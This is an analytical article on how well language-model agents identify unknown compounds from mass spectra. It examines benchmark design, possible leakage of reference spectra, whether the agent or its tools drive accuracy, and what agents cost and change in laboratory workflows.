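The press reports mention functions such as signal cleanup and library search but not the programs that perform them. Anyone trying to reproduce a result needs to know which programs were used, because programs score matches differently and have different default settings, which can determine whether a search finds a match.

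Other developers of mass spectrometry skills do name their software. Scripps AI Enablement's *Identify an unknown compound from an MS/MS spectrum* is a recipe for matching spectra against a library with an agent and the Python package matchms. It produces a table of the best library matches for each spectrum, with their similarity scores and numbers of matching peaks, and records the cleaning and tolerance settings. Scripps AI Enablement calls the result "annotation, not proof".

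K-Dense's *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?* describes a skill for pyOpenMS, a toolkit that also handles earlier stages, such as finding signals in the raw data. The skill consists of an instruction file, 16 scripts and six reference documents, all written for pyOpenMS 3.5.0. If a laboratory reports this version and the settings it used, others have a good chance of repeating the analysis. A chemist who publishes an annotation from Mass Spec Skills will need to find the same information in the agent's report or the skill files.

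### The test on 100 spectra

Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini models could identify molecules from 100 spectra. EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026) gives the most detailed press account of the method. The spectra came from the Enamine REAL collection, which the public library MoNA hosts. REAL is a catalogue of compounds that Enamine, a chemical supplier, can make on request from stock building blocks. Google DeepMind confirmed that every test structure had an entry in PubChem and left out spectra with too few useful fragments.

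Google DeepMind tested three models: the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash and the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. It tested each under three conditions: with neither internet access nor the skills, with internet access only, and with both. IT之家 reports that internet access in the second condition was restricted.

The models attempted each spectrum three times. If each model did so under each condition, the test consisted of 2,700 runs. Runs that lasted more than an hour counted as failures, while those that hit temporary infrastructure or quota errors did not count. The score was the share of exact matches to the correct structure.

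| Model | Neither | Internet only | Internet and skills | Tokens generated per attempt with the skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Below 4% | Below 25% | About 97% | Nearly four times fewer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Below 4% | About 67% to 75% | About 97% | Half as many |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Below 4% | About 67% to 75% | About 97% | Nearly one-fifth fewer |

The first column of results shows that none of the models could reliably work out a structure from a list of peaks. This largely rules out their having memorized MoNA's spectra during training, since they could have used memorized spectra without tools.

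Tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates, are a rough measure of how much work it does. The savings look larger when we count tokens per correct answer. Suppose Flash generates 1,000 tokens per attempt without the skills and 260 with them. Without the skills, at 25% accuracy (slightly better than it achieved), it would need 4,000 tokens per correct answer. With them, at 97% accuracy, it would need about 270, or roughly 15 times fewer. For Carbon, the same calculation gives 1.6 to 1.8 times fewer. The reported savings count only the text that the models generated, not the skill's instructions and the tool output that an agent also has to read.

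### What the 97% covers

With only 100 spectra, the test is too small to show whether one model is a few percentage points better than another. A score of 97 out of 100 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99%. Repeating each spectrum three times helps only a little, because an agent that chooses the wrong isomer once will probably choose it again. Even if all 300 attempts were independent, the interval would run from about 94% to 98%.

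The result also depends on how Google DeepMind combined the three attempts. If one correct answer in three had been enough, an agent that is right only 69% of the time could have scored 97%, provided its errors were independent (1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97). However, the 97% is most likely an average over all attempts, because EconoTimes gives the error rates for the internet-only condition as shares of attempts. A chemist who runs the tool once needs that average.

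Excluding runs that stopped because of infrastructure or quota errors could make the tool look more reliable than it is in use. Infrastructure errors are presumably unrelated to the chemistry, but quota errors are more likely in long runs, and difficult spectra may need longer runs. Whatever the cause, a chemist gets no answer from a run that stops halfway. If one run in 20 stopped this way, the share of runs that end with the right structure would fall from 97% to about 92%. The press reports do not give the number of excluded runs.

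Leaving out spectra with few fragments certainly made the test easier. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use the evidence in a spectrum, because no method can do much with a spectrum that shows only a single water loss. But many compounds in real samples fragment poorly, and noise hides the smaller fragments of faint signals. Spectra from a library of pure compounds are also cleaner than those from blood or soil, where two substances with similar masses often enter the collision chamber together.

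The test result also depends on what counts as an exact match. Software often compares structures by their InChIKey, a 27-character code whose first 14 characters represent how the atoms connect. Two molecules that differ only in their spatial arrangement share those 14 characters but not the full code. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the tool cannot tell mirror-image molecules apart from this kind of data, so the test probably either ignored spatial arrangement or contained few compounds for which it matters.

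Enamine's compounds differ from those in a typical metabolomics study. A chemist usually makes a REAL compound by joining two or three building blocks, often through an amide bond, which breaks readily in the collision chamber. The fragments then tend to correspond to the building blocks, so a bond-breaking simulation should explain them well. Many natural products instead have fused rings that rearrange as they break. However, Enamine's catalogue contains many close relatives that are difficult to distinguish by their fragments, such as pairs of molecules that differ only in the position of a methyl group on a ring.

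The choice of compounds makes the test more convincing in one respect. Few people have written about most made-to-order compounds, so an agent gains little by choosing the best-known candidate. That shortcut accounted for much of the apparent success of citation counts in earlier tests. Drugs and common metabolites would have been easier to guess.

Each structure was guaranteed to be in PubChem, so the result applies only to known compounds. In the 293T cell line that El Abiead and colleagues discuss, only 139 of 871 labelled molecules could be matched to known compounds. If the others are absent from the databases, a tool with 97% accuracy on the 139 would correctly identify about 135 molecules, or 15% of the total.

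None of the press reports gives a result for SIRIUS, MetFrag or any other established program on the same 100 spectra. The internet-only condition shows how much the skills help an agent, but not how the agent compares with the established programs, which chemists can already use directly. If a simple script that ran a library search and then MetFrag also identified 97 of the spectra, the agent would be more convenient but not more accurate, whereas if the script identified only 50, the agent would be a large improvement in accuracy.

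Published results on other data give only a rough idea of what to expect. GLACIER's better result in MassSpecGym was 70.0%, without library search. A score of 97% on structures alone would be far higher, so it is important to know what else the agent could consult.

### Could the agent look up the reference spectra?

The test spectra came from MoNA, a library that anyone can search, and Mass Spec Skills can search reference libraries. If the agent could reach MoNA's copy of a test spectrum, it only had to match the spectrum to itself. The cosine would be 1, or very close to 1 after cleaning. Even isomers as similar as theophylline and paraxanthine are easy to separate if one of the two library spectra is an exact copy of the unknown.

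Press reports of the test, including those by IT之家, 杨 and EconoTimes, do not specify whether Google DeepMind withheld these spectra. If the spectra were available, the 97% measures whether an agent can run a library search and report the result correctly. If they were withheld, it measures whether the agent can find the right structure among PubChem's candidates without a reference spectrum. Finding the structure this way is much harder, and it is the task that matters for the compounds that Google DeepMind describes as already in public databases but without a spectrum.

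There are some reasons to think the spectra were withheld. Google DeepMind presents the tool as a way to identify such compounds, so a test that allowed direct lookup would not support its main claim. The restriction on internet access may have been meant to block sites that contained the answers. A plain lookup should also succeed almost every time, so it would have been an odd test of chemical reasoning.

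The high scores without the skills suggest the opposite. Argon and Carbon identified about 67% to 75% of the molecules with only restricted internet access, far above GLACIER's 39.5% on lists of isomers. Perhaps they found the reference spectra online. They may also have written their own bond-breaking scripts and searched PubChem, and Enamine's compounds may be easier to identify than those in MassSpecGym. The scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

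Blocking MoNA alone would not have been enough, because public libraries copy one another's spectra and the same recording could be available elsewhere under a different identifier. The libraries may also contain a spectrum of the same compound measured at a different collision energy, which would often still reveal the answer. A strict test would require removing every spectrum of the test compounds from every library the agent can reach. It would be easier to measure new compounds and keep their spectra private until the test is over, as the organisers of the CASMI contests did.

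### What the tool returns for a compound in no database

If a library search fails but the structure is in PubChem, the agent can still find it by database retrieval. EconoTimes points out that this gives a chemist candidates to assess but does not independently confirm a molecule. If the structure is in no database, the agent returns a predicted formula, peak labels and a detailed annotation table, according to IT之家.

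If caffeine were such an unknown, its annotation table might look like this:

| Measured m/z | Formula of the ion | Mass error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195.0867 | C8H11N4O2⁺ | −5 ppm | Intact molecule with an added proton |
| 138.0656 | C6H8N3O⁺ | −4 ppm | Loss of C2H3NO |
| 110.0711 | C5H8N3⁺ | −2 ppm | Further loss of CO |

The table is useful to a chemist. The first loss suggests a nitrogen atom with a methyl group next to a carbon–oxygen double bond, and the formula shows how many atoms remain to be placed. All three errors are negative, so the instrument may need recalibrating. But the table does not show how the remaining atoms connect or where the other two methyl groups are. On the Schymanski scale, it supports a formula at level 4, with some evidence about parts of the structure.

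The press reports do not mention a de novo generator among the skills. A chemist with an unrecorded compound could give the formula from Mass Spec Skills to a generator such as MS-GPT or FRIGID and check the proposed structures against the annotated peaks.

First, however, the chemist has to realise that the compound is unrecorded. A database search usually returns candidates anyway, because PubChem contains other structures with the same formula, and some of them will probably explain most of the compound's peaks. The agent then has to judge that even the best candidate is not good enough.

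The 100-spectrum test did not measure how well the agent recognises compounds missing from PubChem, because every right answer was in PubChem. Suppose a sample contains 100 unknowns, half of them in PubChem, and the agent correctly identifies 97% of that half. If it also names a structure for each of the other 50, fewer than half of its answers are right. If it recognises 40 of those 50 as unrecorded and gives only their formulas, it names 60 structures, of which about 81% are right. A laboratory would need to know this percentage for its own samples before relying on the structures the agent names.

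## What the language model adds to the tools it calls

Google DeepMind tested the same three language models with and without its skills, so the jump to about 97% shows how much the tools help a language model. Most chemists, however, already have the tools and want to know whether adding a language model improves the results. Answering that requires running the same tools with and without a language model directing them.

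### The case for the agent

Brunck and colleagues name chemical reasoning as Gemini's part in the pairing, which implies that the model improves the identifications themselves. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model without tools can identify almost no molecules from their spectra.
2. With the tools, it identifies nearly all of them.
3. Without the language model, the tools would identify fewer.
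4. Adding a language model to the tools therefore improves identification.

In Google DeepMind's results, all three models scored below 4% with neither skills nor internet access, which supports the premise about models without tools. 杨 adds that the workflow depends on exact-mass calculations, searches of libraries with millions of compounds and simulated bond breaking, so a language model cannot complete it alone.

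The 97% supports the premise about models with tools, but only for compounds in PubChem, and the agent may have been able to look up the reference spectra, possibly in PubChem itself. Asher and colleagues point out that some PubChem pages show the five tallest peaks of spectra from MoNA and other libraries. If PubChem has copied MoNA's Enamine spectra, blocking MoNA would not have hidden them from an agent that could open PubChem.

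The test provides no evidence for the remaining premise, because none of its conditions ran the tools without a model.

A language model could make the answers more accurate in two ways. It could propose a compound from the literature it was trained on when no tool does, or it could rank the tools' candidates better than the tools' own scores do. If it only carries out the steps correctly, a skilled analyst with the same tools would be just as accurate, and the benefit would be the time saved.

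### Adding the tools one at a time

A November 2026 study by Asher and colleagues comes closest to separating these contributions. They gave Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, more tools in each experiment, and designed the test to show whether the model recognises a compound or works it out.

One experiment used 100 spectra from the MassSpecGym test set, each from a different compound. Half the compounds are well documented, with at least 100 linked papers in the biomedical database PubMed, an entry in its subject index and a common name. The other half have no linked papers, no index entry and only a systematic name, which describes the compound's structure. A language model's training data probably includes a lot about the first group and little or nothing about the second.

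The comparison is fair only if the spectra in both groups are equally informative. Asher and colleagues therefore picked 50 undocumented compounds at random and paired each with the documented compound closest to it in precursor m/z and number of fragments. The adduct also matched in 48 of the pairs, and the instrument type in 41. They did not match collision energy, which was higher for the documented compounds (a median of 45 electronvolts, compared with 30). They excluded spectra with fewer than four fragment peaks.

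For each spectrum, the model received the peaks, the precursor m/z and the true formula, and returned five ranked structures. An answer was correct if its atoms were connected as in the true structure. The agent could make up to 20 tool calls per spectrum, but it could not browse the web, open files or run code, so it had no way to look up an answer.

The first tool labels each peak with the parts of the formula that fit its mass. The second, GLACIER, predicts the spectrum of any structure the agent proposes. The third is a de novo generator, for which Asher and colleagues tried FRIGID, MS-GPT and their own LSM-GEN in turn. The table gives the share of spectra for which the first-ranked structure was right.

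| Tools available to the model | Documented | Undocumented | Generator alone, documented | Generator alone, undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% | – | – |
| Peak labels | 62% | 2% | – | – |
| Peak labels, GLACIER | 56% | 2% | – | – |
| Peak labels, GLACIER, FRIGID | 68% | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| Peak labels, GLACIER, MS-GPT | 86% | 26% | 48% | 18% |
| Peak labels, GLACIER, LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% | 60% | 32% |

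Peak labels and GLACIER made no difference for the undocumented compounds. Both help an agent check a structure it has already proposed. If the agent never proposes the right structure, they can only help it reject wrong ones. The 2% figure rose only when a generator supplied structures that the model would not have proposed itself.

Among the documented compounds, the differences between the first three rows may well be due to chance. Asher and colleagues call GLACIER mildly counterproductive because the score fell from 62% to 56% when they added it, but that is a net loss of only three spectra out of 50.

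### Recognising a compound or working it out

Without tools, the model identified 26 of the 50 documented compounds and one of the 50 undocumented ones. The spectra contain enough information to identify some of the undocumented compounds, since MS-GPT alone identified nine of them and LSM-GEN alone identified 16. Asher and colleagues conclude that the language model mostly recalls compounds it has read about. Its first choices for the undocumented group were also far from the right structures, with an average fingerprint similarity of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the documented group.

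Recalling a compound can look like interpreting its spectrum. For example, anyone who has read much chemistry will think of caffeine on seeing the formula C8H10N4O2, and can then explain the peaks at m/z 138 and 110 as losses from caffeine. The explanation is correct, but the formula alone suggested the answer. Asher and colleagues' experiments do not include a run with the formula and no peaks, which would show how much of the 52% depends on the spectrum.

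PubChem shows spectra for 31 of the 100 compounds, and the model may have read those pages during training and recalled them. It identified 61% of these compounds without tools, compared with 12% of the rest. The generators did about equally well on both groups, so easier spectra do not explain the gap.

The percentages imply that the model identified 18 of the 25 documented compounds with a spectrum on PubChem and 8 of the 25 without one. They also imply that it identified one of the six undocumented compounds with a spectrum there and none of the other 44. PubChem's spectra cannot fully explain the model's better results on documented compounds, since it identified 8 of the 25 that had no spectrum there but only 1 of the 50 undocumented compounds.

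Some of the failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens. Without tools, it reached an answer within its limit of 64,000 tokens per response for only 68% of the documented compounds and 46% of the undocumented ones. For the others, Asher and colleagues told it to answer from the analysis it had already done. A higher limit might help a little, but the model got at most one right of the 23 undocumented compounds on which it did finish.

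The undocumented compounds are also somewhat harder for software that was not trained on scientific papers. All three generators did two to four times worse on them, probably because their training data contained fewer close relatives of these molecules. The language model did 26 times worse. That ratio is very imprecise because the model got only one undocumented compound right, but a gap of 50 percentage points is much too large to be chance.

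Google DeepMind's result without tools fits this pattern. Few people have written about the company's made-to-order test compounds, so they resemble Asher and colleagues' undocumented group. The Gemini models scored below 4% on them, and Claude Opus 5 scored 2%, or one success in 50. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score runs from nearly 0% to about 11%, so these scores don't show that either company's models are better at this. Claude also had the advantage of being given the formula, whereas 杨 describes the Gemini models as working from the peak list alone.

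Older models did worse still. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, gave four of them the MassSpecGym spectra with the formulas: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Their prompt led the models through the steps a chemist would take. The first is to calculate the number of rings and double bonds from the formula:

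rings + double bonds = C − H/2 + N/2 + 1

For caffeine this gives 8 − 5 + 2 + 1 = 6, which matches its two rings and four double bonds. The models then had to pick out the main peaks, interpret the lost pieces, join the fragments into a molecule and write ten candidate structures.

None of the four models produced a correct structure, even with ten attempts per spectrum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a valid molecule 94% of the time, but only about 4% of its structures had the right number of rings and double bonds, and almost none had the formula given in the prompt.

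An example from Wang and colleagues shows how loosely the model's reasoning and its answer can be connected. The formula was C4H11N, which has only five atoms besides hydrogen. The model explained a gap of 4 daltons between two peaks as a possible loss of ethylene, which weighs 28 daltons. Two of its ten proposals had one carbon atom too many, and three repeated other proposals in a different notation.

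Much of the gap between Claude Opus 5's 27% across both groups and these zeros could come from the choice of compounds. Half of Asher and colleagues' compounds are well documented by design, but in the full test set only 268 of 2,982 compounds (9%) have at least 100 linked papers, and 1,290 (43%) have none.

### How well the agent ranks a generator's candidates

When the agent used a generator, it did better than that generator did alone. To help show why, the counts below separate the structures on the generator's list from those the language model added itself. They follow from Asher and colleagues' percentages, and each row covers 50 spectra.

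| Generator and compounds | Right structure on the list | Generator ranked it first | Agent ranked it first | Right structures the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID, documented | 15 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| MS-GPT, documented | 29 | 24 | 28 | 15 |
| LSM-GEN, documented | 32 | 30 | 31 | 9 |
| FRIGID, undocumented | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| MS-GPT, undocumented | 18 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| LSM-GEN, undocumented | 20 | 16 | 19 | 0 |

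For documented compounds, most of the agent's advantage comes from memory. With MS-GPT, it identified 43 spectra correctly, including 15 for which MS-GPT's candidates did not include the right structure. The prompt probably encouraged the use of memory, because it included an instruction to write down the model's own candidates before calling any tool, so that the generator's list would not displace what the model remembered. Asher and colleagues used the same prompt in all the experiments with tools, so they cannot tell how much this instruction helped.

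For undocumented compounds, the model has little memorized information to draw on and can only choose from the list of candidates. The agent usually ranked the right structure first if it was on the list, and was nearly always wrong if it wasn't. Across all the experiments, at most 14% of the errors were cases where the right structure was available to the agent but not ranked first. Asher and colleagues therefore describe the agent as an effective ranker whose accuracy depends on the candidates it receives, and expect further gains to come from better candidate generators.

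The model also seems to use the spectrum to some extent when it ranks structures. It got some undocumented compounds right, and it could not have favoured those because they were well known, since nobody has written about them. But there are few such compounds, and the evidence that the agent ranks them better than the generators do is weak. It got three more of them right than FRIGID, four more than MS-GPT and three more than LSM-GEN.

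The agent's lead of four spectra over MS-GPT could be due to chance. If the agent had no real advantage, each would be equally likely to win any spectrum on which they disagreed. Even if they disagreed on only four spectra, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. For a lead of three, the chance would be at least one in four. All three comparisons favour the agent, but they use the same 50 spectra and the same language model, so they are not independent evidence. For the documented compounds, the agent leads by 22, 19 and 10 spectra, and Asher and colleagues report that all three leads are statistically significant.

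The comparison also doesn't separate the language model's contribution from that of other software, because the agent could use peak labels and GLACIER while the generator alone could not. A short script could use GLACIER to predict a spectrum for each of MS-GPT's candidates, then rank the candidates by how similar their predicted spectra are to the measured one. If the script also ranked 13 of the 18 available structures first, the language model would have added nothing for undocumented compounds.

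There is some reason to doubt that GLACIER was responsible for most of the agent's performance. With MS-GPT or LSM-GEN, the agent needed only about three tool calls per spectrum, at least one of them to the generator, so it cannot have simulated more than a few candidates unless one call handles several. Still, only running such a script would settle the question.

The overall scores depend on the equal split between well-documented and undocumented compounds. With that split, the agent with MS-GPT identifies 56% of the compounds, MS-GPT alone 33% and the language model alone 27%. If only 10% of the unknowns in a sample were well documented, the same accuracies within each group would give about 32%, 21% and 7%.

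The study's authors all work for Matterworks, which makes LSM-GEN, and own shares in the company. The conclusion that progress depends on specialist tools suits a company that develops one. Matterworks has not disclosed LSM-GEN's design, so outsiders cannot easily check the LSM-GEN results. However, the main finding does not depend on them, because adding MS-GPT, which comes from another group, also raised accuracy on undocumented compounds from 2% to 26%. LSM-GEN's overall lead over MS-GPT as a tool is three spectra out of 100, too few to show that it is better.

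Asher and colleagues tested only Opus 5, which they note is not the strongest language model on every scientific task. A stronger model might rank better or recall more. With MS-GPT, though, better ranking could raise the score on undocumented compounds from 26% to at most 36%. Any further improvement would require the model to propose the missing structures itself, which Opus 5 almost never managed for these compounds.

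### Why three unequal models scored alike

With only internet access, Gemini Flash did much worse than the larger Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, but with the skills all three scored about the same. EconoTimes notes that Flash with the skills also beat both larger models without them.

The most natural explanation is that the tools determine the answer and the model only has to run them. Without the skills, a model has to work out how to query PubChem or write a script that simulates breaking bonds, and stronger models are better at this. The skills supply both, so the difference in ability no longer matters much.

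Asher and colleagues instead tested the same model with each of three generators, and accuracy on undocumented compounds ranged from 12% to 38%. Together, the two tests suggest that the choice of tool affects accuracy more than the choice of model. But the tasks differ, because Google DeepMind's agent could search PubChem for structures and Asher and colleagues' agent could not.

The equal scores could also mean that the test was too easy to separate the models. With only 100 spectra, a small difference in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. If some of the test compounds have isomers that no tool can distinguish, those compounds would limit every model's score equally. And if the agent could look up the reference spectra, all three models would do well with little judgement. A test on which the best model scores around 60% would be much more informative.

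Even if the three models really are equally accurate with the skills, a script might not be able to replace them, because all three may contribute the same thing. For example, each might reject the formula closest in mass because none of the fragments fit it, then try the next formula. A simple script that always takes the closest formula would give the wrong answer, so all three models would outperform it by the same margin.

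A language model also needs some minimum ability for the tools to be of much use. In Wang and colleagues' test, the smaller Llama 3 model gave an answer in the required format for only 2% of the spectra, so it could hardly have run a series of tools. Flash is a lightweight model by current standards, but it is clearly above that minimum. For known compounds like those in the test, there is no evidence that paying for a larger Gemini model would improve accuracy. The test does not show whether a larger model would help with harder tasks, such as judging whether a compound is in PubChem.

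### Other agents and what their developers compared them with

Asher and colleagues' review of mass spectrometry agents finds that developers typically compare the complete agent with an outside method or with the same model without any tools. Comparing the agent with the bare model, as Google DeepMind does, measures what the tools add. The bare models in these studies are old or small, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano. A newer model might do better without tools, which would make the tools appear to add less.

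*MSAgent*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues, describes an agent with more than 50 tools. They tested it on the 2016 and 2022 CASMI challenges using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right structure (1 for first place, 0.5 for second). The agent raised this average by more than 10% and improved or preserved the rank of the right structure in 95% of cases.

The 10% gain is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Asher and colleagues describe the baseline as GPT-4o without tools. Li and colleagues write that the agent "boosts retrieval performance" and preserves ranks, which sounds more like a comparison with an existing ranking from an ordinary retrieval program. If so, this is close to the comparison chemists need, although the agent's other tools could still account for part of the gain.

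CASMI is also a problematic test because the answers to both rounds were public long before it was run and the compounds are mostly well known. The parody program Mad Hatter did well on the 2016 spectra by using irrelevant facts to pick out the well-known candidate. A language model can pick out well-known compounds without being given such facts, so it could improve the ranking on CASMI without using the spectrum. Running MSAgent on undocumented compounds, as Asher and colleagues did with their agent, would show whether the gain remains.

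Li and colleagues also compared MSAgent with GPT-4o. MSAgent's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.44 with its results, whereas GPT-4o's had a correlation of −0.22, meaning GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it did worse. MSAgent's confidence can therefore help a chemist decide which answers to check first, but the correlation is moderate, so many confident answers will still be wrong. The comparison again measures what the tools add to a model.

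MetaboAnnotate, from Soha Hassoun's group at Tufts University, uses agents to run three programs that predict fragments and choose a structure by consensus vote. Asher and colleagues report that it ranked the right structure first for 36.5% of the CASMI 2016 spectra and 28.2% of the 2022 ones. The best programs in the original 2016 contest reached just over 30% from the spectrum alone, and CSI:FingerID later reached 49.6% on part of the same data when given the true formula. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the spectra and candidate lists may differ, but they do not suggest that the agents outperform a single good program. The natural baseline would be a script that counts the same three votes, which doesn't require a language model.

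MS4MS (2025) has one agent for the formula and another for the structure. The structure agent searches spectral libraries by cosine similarity and reasons from the closest matches, much as a chemist does with a molecular network. Asher and colleagues cite 92.0% for MS4MS on the MassSpecGym test set, but this is the share of correct formulas (level 4 on the Schymanski scale), so it is not comparable with the 97% for Mass Spec Skills, which is the share of correct structures.

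The most convincing practical result comes from an agent that Xianghu Wang, Mingxun Wang and colleagues built on the GNPS2 platform in June 2026. It looks for the products that the body makes from a drug. Its tools align the spectrum of an unknown with that of a known compound, calculate formulas, list possible structures and match fragments to parts of those structures. Other tools predict spectra and check the mass, adduct and retention time.

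Caffeine's products theobromine, theophylline and paraxanthine show why aligning the spectra is useful. Each lacks one of caffeine's methyl groups, and all three appear at m/z 181.0720. Theobromine shares caffeine's fragment at 138.0662, so the missing methyl group must have been on the piece that breaks off. In theophylline and paraxanthine, that fragment is 14.0157 lighter, so the methyl group is missing from the part that remains. Aligning the spectra therefore identifies theobromine, but the chemist needs other evidence to tell theophylline from paraxanthine.

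According to Asher and colleagues, the GNPS2 agent proposed structures for several metabolites that nobody had annotated before, and experiments later confirmed those structures. This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because nobody knew the answers when the agent proposed them. But it does not show that the language model was necessary, since a specialist in drug metabolism with the same alignment and prediction tools might have found the same molecules, perhaps more slowly.

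The language model's contribution is easiest to see in *MetaboT* (Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues, 2025), a system that does not identify spectra. It lets chemists ask questions about plant compounds in ordinary English. The answers are in a knowledge graph, a database that links spectra, structures, species and biological effects. Searching it normally requires SPARQL, a specialised query language.

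Suppose a chemist asks which bioactive compounds occur in the plant *Tabernaemontana coffeoides*. One agent checks that the database can answer such a question and contains the plant. Another looks up the plant's identifier in Wikidata, because language models tend to invent identifiers. A third writes the query and runs it. If the query returns nothing, the system revises it and tries again, since an empty result may mean a faulty query or missing data.

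Asher and colleagues report that MetaboT, Bekbergenova and colleagues' system, answered 83.7% of 49 expert-written questions correctly, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o in a single attempt without the tools. As in the other studies, this gap measures what the tools add. Here we also know that the database would answer none of the 49 questions without a language model, because it cannot process English. A chemist who doesn't know SPARQL would therefore get nothing from the database alone. For a chemist who can write the queries, MetaboT adds speed and convenience, but its answers still need checking, since about one in six was wrong.

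## What an agent changes in a laboratory's daily work

Laboratories automated much of this work long before language models could run tools. According to *Mass spectrometry data processing in MZmine 3* (2023), going through the data of an untargeted experiment by hand is practically impossible. In mzmine or MS-DIAL, a chemist sets up the steps once, and the program applies them to every file. *Reproducible mass spectrometry data processing and compound annotation in MZmine 3*, by Heuckeroth, Damiani and colleagues, provides a protocol for this. GNPS runs similar workflows on its own servers for uploaded data.

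Software makers have also removed much of the need to copy data between programs. Bright Giant (2025) announced in November that users could start SIRIUS from a table of signals in mzmine without transferring data by hand. MassHunter Explorer, from the instrument maker Agilent, has a "Send to SIRIUS" function.

Sartain, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Drug Metabolite Identification with a Streamlined Software Workflow*, used this function to find the breakdown products of verapamil, a heart drug. They mixed the drug with enzymes from human liver and took samples over an hour. Explorer found 6,131 groups of signals in 42 data files. The researchers kept the 274 compounds that had increased between the start and 45 minutes, then narrowed these to 52 by comparing them with drug-free samples, and to eight by examining how the amount of each compound changed over time.

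SIRIUS searched for these eight among 377 structures that another program, BioTransformer, had predicted as possible products of verapamil. It ranked norverapamil first for one of the eight, and a reference standard confirmed that identification. In a follow-up, Agilent's *Drug Metabolite Identification with a Streamlined Software Workflow* (2026), the same approach cut 7,501 signals to 88, and SIRIUS identified 27 of them from a list of 1,946 predicted products.

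### The manual steps that remain

In the verapamil study, people still had to choose the comparisons and cut-offs, judge 52 curves, decide which reactions BioTransformer should simulate, and review the candidates. The table compares this kind of workflow with what an agent could do.

| Work | With existing software | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and measure samples | People do it | People do it |
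| Choose processing settings | A chemist tries values or reuses old ones | The agent proposes values, and a chemist checks them |
| Move data between programs | Built-in links, or export and import by hand | The agent writes and runs the commands |
| Select the signals that matter | A chemist defines the statistical comparison | The agent can run it, but needs to know the study design |
| Compare candidate structures | A chemist reads scores and peaks | The agent ranks them and drafts the evidence for review |
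| Confirm a structure | A chemist measures a reference standard | A chemist measures a reference standard |

Mass Spec Skills covers only part of this, because it starts from an MS/MS spectrum. A laboratory would still need mzmine, Explorer or a similar program to narrow 6,131 groups of signals down to eight interesting ones. An agent saves little time when only eight spectra are left and a button sends them to SIRIUS. It could save much more in a laboratory that has unlinked programs and no programmer, or when a chemist has a question that no existing workflow covers.

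Chemists remain responsible for assessing the structures an agent proposes, according to EconoTimes. If an agent proposed structures for 5,000 spectra and a chemist spent two minutes on each spectrum, the review would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

### Letting an agent write the processing script

An agent can also run the earlier steps through a toolkit such as pyOpenMS. In June 2026 K-Dense published a 250-run study of whether its pyOpenMS skill helps. The ten tasks ranged from calculating the mass of a peptide to finding and comparing signals in two samples. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each attempted every task five times with the skill and five without. In the other 50 runs, Haiku's prompt included an instruction to use the skill.

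K-Dense publishes the skill, so it has an interest in the result. It also chose the tasks, and several depend on functions that the skill explains and that changed in the latest version of pyOpenMS. But a script graded the answers, and K-Dense has released the transcripts for others to check.

| Model and condition | Runs passed | Runs that used the skill | pyOpenMS errors per run | Time per task |
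|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no skill | 48 of 50 | – | 1.00 | 42 s |
| Sonnet, skill available | 50 of 50 | 98% | 0.08 | 34 s |
| Haiku, no skill | 37 of 50 | – | 3.74 | 122 s |
| Haiku, skill available | 43 of 50 | 8% | 3.00 | 84 s |
| Haiku, told to use the skill | 44 of 50 | 100% | 0.52 | 31 s |

The pass rates are weak evidence for the skill. Haiku passed six more runs when the skill was available, but it used the skill in only four of the 50, so at least two of the extra passes must have another cause, probably chance. The drop in errors is much more convincing. On tasks that involved the changed functions, Sonnet took 36 seconds with the skill and 69 without it. On routine tasks, the skill slowed Sonnet from 24 seconds to 32.

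The most worrying failures produced no error message. In one run without the skill, Sonnet gave the m/z of a peptide with two charges as 574.26 instead of 583.27. The difference of 9.01, multiplied by two charges, is 18.02 daltons, so the calculation had probably left out a molecule of water. In another run, Sonnet wrote the list of possible adducts in a notation that pyOpenMS does not accept. The program ran normally but labelled no adducts, which could lead a chemist to treat a compound's sodium adduct as a separate compound.

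Poor settings can distort results as much as faulty code. On one file, pyOpenMS found about 8,600 signals with its default settings and about 390 with sensible ones. Haiku returned a greatly inflated list in 13 of 15 runs without the skill and in none of the 15 runs where it had to use the skill. K-Dense did not include a fixed pipeline in the comparison, but a script already tested by an expert would return the same 390 or so signals every time without the lab paying for a language model.

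mzio, the company behind mzmine, has instead added an assistant to software that laboratories already use. SelectScience's *mzassist adds AI to mass spectrometry* describes mzassist, launched in 2026, as a vendor-neutral AI for workflows, "parameter optimization and data control". Choosing settings is a sensible job for an assistant, given how much they can change the result. If the chemist saves the chosen settings, mzmine can apply them to later samples without the assistant having to choose again.

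### What 5,000 spectra would cost

Brunck and colleagues present Mass Spec Skills as a way to interpret spectra "at scale", so the cost per spectrum matters. The press reports don't give this cost for Mass Spec Skills, but Asher and colleagues calculated it for their own agent, which used Claude Opus 5 with a de novo generator. The table extends their figures to a study with 5,000 spectra.

| Generator | Alone, per spectrum | With the agent, per spectrum | Alone, 5,000 spectra | With the agent, 5,000 spectra |
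|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-GPT | $0.036 | $1.15 | $180 | $5,750 |
| LSM-GEN | $0.046 | $1.26 | $230 | $6,300 |
| FRIGID | $0.043 | $1.52 | $215 | $7,600 |

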